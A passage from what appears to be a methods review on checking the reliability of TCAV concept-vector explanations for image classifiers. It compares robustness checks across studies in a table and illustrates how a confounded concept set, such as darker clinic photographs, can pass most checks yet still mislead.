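| Source of the concept and comparison sets | Not stated | Outside database for both | Training and validation data for both | Recommended |
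| Similarity to the training or target data | No | No | Same source, but not measured | Tested on Elements, Broden and CUB |
| Results from a second concept dataset | No | No | No | Tested on one scene classifier |
| Repeated draws | Yes | 20 | 200 | Tested on several kinds of data |
| Several layers | Not stated | One layer | Three layers | Tested on Elements and ImageNet |
| Several trained networks | No | 48, with different designs or training data | Five of the same design | Tested on one heart-rhythm design |

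These checks have been tested only in a limited sense. In the similarity check, the divergence estimate predicted errors in recognising concepts, but nobody in these studies showed that it predicts errors in TCAV scores. Repeating the analysis with a second dataset, another layer or a retrained network can reveal a disagreement, but it doesn't show which result is right. Drawing the examples repeatedly shows how much a score depends on chance, and this is most informative when the concept examples change along with the comparison examples.

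A result can also pass most of the checks and still be wrong. Suppose all the examples of a blue-whitish veil come from a clinic with dark photographs, while the comparison pictures come from clinics with brighter photographs. The vector will include darkness in every draw, probably in several layers, and in each retrained network. Examples from a second clinic could expose the error, as could darkening the photographs without adding a veil. For a suspected shortcut, editing the picture is often easy. An engineer can paste the hospital tag onto X-rays that lack it, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and count how many predictions change.
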